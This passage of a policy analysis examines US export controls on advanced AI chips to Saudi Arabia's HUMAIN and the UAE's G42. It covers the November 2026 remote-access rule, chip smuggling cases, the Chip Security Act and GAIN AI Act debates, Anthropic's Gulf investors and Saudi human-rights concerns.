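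Some of these ties involve HUMAIN. Aramco now owns 49% of the company, and HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco's digital business. HUMAIN's newest Arabic model comes from MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai.

Amin has said that HUMAIN will not buy equipment from Huawei. The promise matters because Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips and a big supplier of the networks that connect them. But it applies only to HUMAIN, and Huawei and Alibaba can still sell cloud services to other Saudi customers. It also covers only what HUMAIN buys, while US officials worry at least as much about who uses the American chips. HUMAIN does not seem to have published a detailed commitment on Chinese users, although its licence very likely contains one.

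G42 had gone further when it received the same approval. Under American pressure, it sold its investments in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested. The deal also came with security assurances to the US government. The UAE could point to this record of compliance when it asked for better terms.

### The UAE joins the trusted group

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 and a related group, D:3, to A:5, a group of trusted partners. The UAE is the first Arab country in A:5, which also includes Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, 2026). The change makes it easier to sell the UAE some military equipment, satellites and industrial technology.

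BIS also approved the Emirati government and selected companies to receive AI chips without individual licences. The companies include G42, its cloud business Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). A company that BIS has not approved would presumably still need a licence.

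Commerce gave mainly security reasons. It cited decades of work with the UAE against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes that began the 2026 war. It also cited the UAE's status as a major US defence partner, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Ticaret Bakanlığı BAE'ye yönelik ihracat kontrollerini hafifletiyor* (2026). Commerce described the UAE as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure is far above official estimates, so it probably includes other assets or promised spending. Commerce said the UAE had committed to preventing the diversion of American technology.

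Commerce does not appear to have explained why it left Saudi Arabia out. The UAE's role in the war, its earlier break with Chinese suppliers and its agreement to match investments probably made its case stronger together. HUMAIN was also only 14 months old and had been receiving licensed chips for about half that time. Military ties alone can't explain the difference, because Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025.

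| | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Main local buyer | HUMAIN | G42 |
| Largest plan from Trump's May 2025 trip | Up to 500 MW each with Nvidia and AMD, some of AMD's in the US | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi |
| Annual chip quota | None reported | 500,000, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Approval in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents |
| Position since July 2026 | Group D:4; chips need a licence | Group A:5; approved buyers need no individual licence |

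xAI can now bring chips into the UAE without applying for a licence, but chips for the 500 MW site it plans with HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia still need one, even though xAI is American. HUMAIN must also persuade lenders and customers to commit to data centres before it knows whether Commerce will approve all the chips. An approved Emirati operator no longer has this problem, at least while the exemption lasts.

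### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, American export law focused mainly on where the chips were and who owned them. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore often rent them in another country, unless the data centre's licence forbade it.

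BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrowed this gap. It uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because the president had ordered federal agencies to change the term. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he or she had never seen another such case.

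The rule repeals the Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations for 18 months after Commerce decided not to enforce it. It also restores the older licence requirement for D:4 and two other groups, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Saudi Arabia therefore faces the same basic requirement as it did at the time of the Riyadh forum. The rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. If the exporter files reports, American companies are exempt in those five countries, but not in Saudi Arabia.

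The restriction on remote access applies everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will judge each application separately, so the rule does not ban such exports outright.

Each B300 has a TPP of 56,000, so about 214 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud uses servers with eight of these chips, so it could give Chinese customers the use of 26 whole servers without crossing the threshold. Those servers would draw about half a megawatt, or 1.4% of the 35 MW that HUMAIN plans for the service.

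Even 214 chips are enough to adapt an existing language model. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. For humain-m3, with about 23 billion active parameters and a trillion tokens of added Arabic text, that is about 140 billion trillion operations. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 214 B300s could finish in eight or nine days. Training a leading model from scratch takes far more computation, so the threshold blocks Chinese companies' largest projects but still allows them to adapt existing models.

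Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network and function as one. The rule also covers changes of use. If HUMAIN imported chips for Saudi customers and later rented enough of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence at that point. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days from the rule's start, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

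Much of HUMAIN's added work will be checking customers. A company registered in Riyadh or Dubai counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, so HUMAIN needs to know who owns its customers and whether they are buying computing power for someone else. The restriction depends on who receives the computing power, so it does not stop a Saudi ministry from running DeepSeek or humain-m3 on HUMAIN's chips. But HUMAIN could need a licence if MiniMax's own staff used a large number of those chips to train the next version of humain-m3, even though HUMAIN had ordered the model.

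The new restriction may affect Emirati operators more than Saudi ones. HUMAIN already imported its chips under licence conditions, whereas G42 had not needed individual licences for only the four months before the rule was issued. G42 can still import chips without individual licences to serve ordinary customers, but not to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the Emirati government has a reason to police its data centres if it wants to stay in A:5.

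## The dispute over sending advanced AI chips to the Gulf

The Trump administration defends the Gulf deals as a way to win customers for American technology before China does. Senior Republicans and Democrats worry that China will end up using the chips. Some researchers and rights groups also object to putting so much computing power in monarchies that jail their critics.

### The American AI stack and sovereign AI

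David Sacks, the main advocate of the deals in the White House, judged the AI race by market share. In his view, the United States would have won if most of the world was running American models on American chips in five years, and China would have won if most of the world was running DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Developers who have learned to build on one company's chips are slow to switch, so Sacks wanted American firms to sell early and widely. The administration calls the full set of American chips, cloud services and models the American AI stack. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, by September 2025 he was warning that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, and that the United States could lose the race unless it sold more to its allies. The Commerce Department similarly said that the licences of November 2025 would promote "continued American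 AI dominance".

In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States should add capacity abroad as well as at home. He concedes that 35,000 chips is a modest start but thinks the approvals matter as a precedent for much larger ones.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes a different case to the buyers. He promotes sovereign AI, the idea that a country should own or control the data centres, data and models its AI depends on. He told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that a country's data holds its culture and history, so the country should use that data to produce its own AI. At the Riyadh forum he compared AI to electricity and the internet. Sovereign AI is also good for Nvidia, which otherwise depends on a few giant American cloud companies for much of its revenue.

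Huang presented the chips to Saudi Arabia as a source of independence, while Sacks told Americans that they would tie the kingdom to the United States. Sacks was probably closer to the truth about hardware. HUMAIN owns its chips but needs American permission to buy each new generation, and older ones lose much of their value within a few years.

### Huawei's output and the loyalty of buyers

Sacks's argument depends on China being able to supply the Gulf if the United States refused, but in 2025 China could not have supplied much. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips during the year, most or all of them for Chinese companies. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about a third as fast as a GB300 at 16-bit calculations, so the year's output would have matched about 62,000 GB300s. The two November licences, for HUMAIN and G42, together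 allowed 70,000. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered only a few thousand older chips to customers in the Gulf and Thailand and had not closed a deal.

Huawei was expanding, and Bloomberg later reported that it planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even those would be equivalent to fewer than 200,000 GB300s, less than a third of what HUMAIN alone announced in Washington. Sacks could fairly reply that buyers form habits early and that Huawei will not stay small. But the shortage of Chinese chips gave the United States a strong bargaining position in 2025, and it could have asked for more in return without losing the sale.

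The argument also assumes that buyers who start with American technology will stay with it. China's experience shows that a government that wants to move away from it can get far in a few years, although Chinese developers had long built on Nvidia chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. American export controls caused much of this decline, but so did Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

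Saudi Arabia has not tried to leave, and HUMAIN's promise to avoid Huawei equipment supports Sacks's argument. But by Sacks's own test HUMAIN is half a success, because it uses American chips while its newest Arabic model comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. Selling American chips to a country does not seem to keep it using American models, probably because the best open models now come from China and run well on Nvidia hardware.

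### Smuggling and remote use

Two days after the Riyadh forum, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the Gulf deals could be dangerous because nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, also wanted safeguards in place before any further agreements. Sacks answered that people talked about AI chips as if a smuggler could carry them in a briefcase. The chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh two tons, he said, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count them.

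Nvidia also played down reports of smuggling. In April 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cited cases in which smugglers had hidden chips in a fake baby bump and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as tall tales. But on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the law, and blamed a supply chain in which the company loses track of its customers' customers.

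Part of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. But the episode weakens Sacks's reply, because inspectors can count racks only if the owner lets them in.

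In another case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026 with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Supermicro is to supply DataVolt's servers under one of the Riyadh deals, but the charge does not appear to concern DataVolt. No public case seems to involve chips licensed to HUMAIN or G42 either. Both companies have more to lose than an obscure reseller, because they want hundreds of thousands more chips and Commerce could refuse further licences after a single serious breach.

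That threat works only if Commerce is willing to carry it out. In November 2026 Axios reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been the only cabinet member to resist a crackdown on rerouting chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. The allegation is unproven. The licence conditions are still secret, and even Soliman, who supports the deals, wants Commerce to publish them.

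Counting racks would not reveal whether Chinese companies were using the chips remotely. The remote-access rule of November 2026 covers the largest of these companies, but it is too new to have a track record.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress for tackling smuggling is to check where exported chips are. Republican Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate a few days before the Riyadh forum. Republican Bill Huizenga, Democrat Bill Foster and six others from both parties introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), two days after the forum. The bill would apply to the Saudi deals, although the idea was not a response to them. It covers advanced chips sent to any foreign country, including trusted ones such as the UAE.

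Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. One possible mechanism measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. China's western border is about 3,000 km from Riyadh, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply to a server in the Saudi capital. A chip in Riyadh could reply in a few milliseconds. A smuggler in China could not fake that speed unless the chip, or at least its secret key, stayed in Riyadh.

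Commerce might not choose this method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 also accepts "periodic" on-site audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move equipment before they arrive, so Rehman wants random visits, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Megaspeed's boxes illustrate the problem. The one-year deadline also matters because HUMAIN plans to install most of its next chips by mid-2027, possibly before Commerce requires any checks.

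Supporters of location checks include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and former Heritage Foundation analyst Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The Action Fund argues that the checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between blocking sales and tolerating smuggling. HUMAIN would benefit from more approvals. Opponents worry about hackers, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that built-in location checks could weaken the chips' security.

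Nvidia opposed the bill. But according to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had privately told Foster the tracking was feasible. Faisal reports that Nvidia now plans to require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. HUMAIN would presumably have to use it.

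The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. It is one of three chip measures that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and Scott gave it on 3 December. The White House had not said whether it supported the three measures when Reuters asked in November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws* (2026).

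### American buyers and the GAIN AI Act

Brad Carson, the president of the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in the group's *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision* that AI chips are scarce, so each one sold abroad is one that American companies can't use.

So far the Gulf has taken few of Nvidia's advanced chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell processors in about a year. He counted each chip as two processors, so that is about 3 million chips. The 70,000 approved for HUMAIN and G42 are about 2% of that total. The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 a year would be about 17%, but American companies would get four-fifths of those chips for their own data centres, so they would not really lose them.

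The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would give American buyers priority for advanced AI chips. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren had it added to the Senate's defence bill in the autumn of 2025, and Banks introduced it as a separate bill on 6 November.

The separate *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require a chipmaker seeking a licence to export to certain countries to first advertise the chips to American buyers and give them at least 15 business days to respond. The chipmaker would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering foreign buyers a better price. Commerce would have to refuse a licence to any company that did not certify this.

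The early draft was alarming for Gulf buyers because it would have given American customers first choice even over allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The November bill is much narrower and applies to "countries of concern", meaning those under an American arms embargo or in BIS's group for state sponsors of terrorism, plus Macau and Hong Kong. Saudi Arabia, a major buyer of American arms, is not one of them, so American companies would have no first claim on HUMAIN's chips.

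The bill might even have sped up some Saudi projects. It would lift some licence requirements for "trusted" American companies that own and control the chips they send abroad, provided they keep most of their computing power in the United States. AWS could have benefited in Riyadh, while HUMAIN would still have needed licences for its own chips.

Critics thought the GAIN AI Act was a mistake. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers will offer less for chips if an American company can step in and buy them at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* compares the bill to the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Sacks pressed Senate Republicans to drop the bill.

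The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December after lobbying by Nvidia. It was still not law a year later. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the administration put the measure's main principles into a January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Banks has since turned to the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures now heading for the defence bill. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for 18 months and require Commerce to certify, before licensing older chips, that the exports would not reduce American supply.

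### Frontier training in autocracies

Compute proliferation, the spread of large AI computing capacity to more countries, would be a concern even if every chip stayed where it was licensed to go. A Gulf government with enough chips could train powerful models for its own military or intelligence services. If American companies trained their most advanced models there, the host government could threaten to cut off the power or try to copy the models.

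The November licence already gives HUMAIN substantial computing power. If all 35,000 chips worked together at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, they could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023, in about a week, based on the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the computing it took. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 25 times larger, so repeating that training would take five or six months. HUMAIN is therefore unlikely to catch up with the leading laboratories using only the chips allowed by this licence, and it also lacks their researchers. The limit on computing would be much less severe for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which could power far more chips.

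Supporters reply that American companies would run most of that campus, and that the Gulf has electricity to spare while American data centres wait years for grid connections. The point about electricity is a good one if power is the main shortage, because Gulf sites would then add to the world's computing capacity. But building there mostly moves capacity out of the United States if the main shortage is chips, as Carson believes. Which shortage matters more may change from year to year. The Iranian strikes on AWS sites in March 2026 also showed that the Gulf is a risky place to keep capacity that the United States could not easily replace.

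### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic has been one of the few AI companies to argue publicly for tighter chip controls. It supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and asked the government to strengthen it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In 2024, Anthropic turned down Saudi money when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its shares in the company, although an Abu Dhabi fund bought some of them.

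In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and said Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

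Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the region. He argued that chips and data centres are part of AI's supply chain, and that an authoritarian government that controlled them could use them for military power or to put pressure on democracies, whereas an investor with a purely financial stake would have no such control. He also thought it was consistent to want a rule against something but reluctantly do it once the rule had failed and competitors were doing it.

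The message drew criticism, including from Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, which contrasts it with Anthropic's founding promise to put safety and ethics first. The criticism is partly unfair, because a shareholder without a board seat, unlike the owner of a data centre, cannot switch off a cluster or copy a model. But a company that expects to need more money has a reason not to offend potential investors, and Amodei's message acknowledged that investors could gain this kind of soft power.

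Two Gulf funds have since invested in Anthropic. The company listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, and MGX of Abu Dhabi co-led the February 2026 round. The Saudi PIF was on neither list. MGX is the more awkward investor because G42, which helped to found it, is also building the Abu Dhabi campus. The same Emirati group therefore has a financial stake in Anthropic and controls the kind of site that Amodei warned about.

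### Human rights

Rights groups object to HUMAIN's owners as well as to what the company might do. A Human Rights Watch report in November 2024 accused the PIF of helping to carry out abuses and benefiting from them. American intelligence concluded in 2021 that the crown prince, who chairs both the fund and HUMAIN, had approved the operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He denies approving it. Saudi Arabia executed at least 356 people in 2025, a record.

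AI could make it easier for the Saudi government to find critics. Saudi courts already punish people severely for what they post online. In 2022 a court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds University, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter. The courts later cut her sentence, and she left prison in 2025. The government has also tried to identify anonymous critics, and in 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of passing users' details to Saudi officials. A model that can process Saudi dialects could scan far more posts than any team of officials, and HUMAIN is building such models and renting computing power to ministries.

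The deals' supporters have said little about this. Trump told the Riyadh forum that the United States would no longer lecture the region on how to live. A more practical reply is that Saudi Arabia could buy surveillance systems from China without conditions. It also needs few chips for surveillance, since sorting social media posts takes far less computing power than training a large model. Refusing HUMAIN chips would therefore probably not prevent surveillance.

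The United States could still refuse to supply chips for use by the Saudi police and security services. BIS has had a policy since 2020 of considering human rights when it reviews most export licences, so it could have barred HUMAIN from serving those agencies. The conditions that Commerce mentioned in November 2025 cover only security and reporting. The bills in Congress are meant to keep the chips from China and would not limit what the Saudi government does with them.
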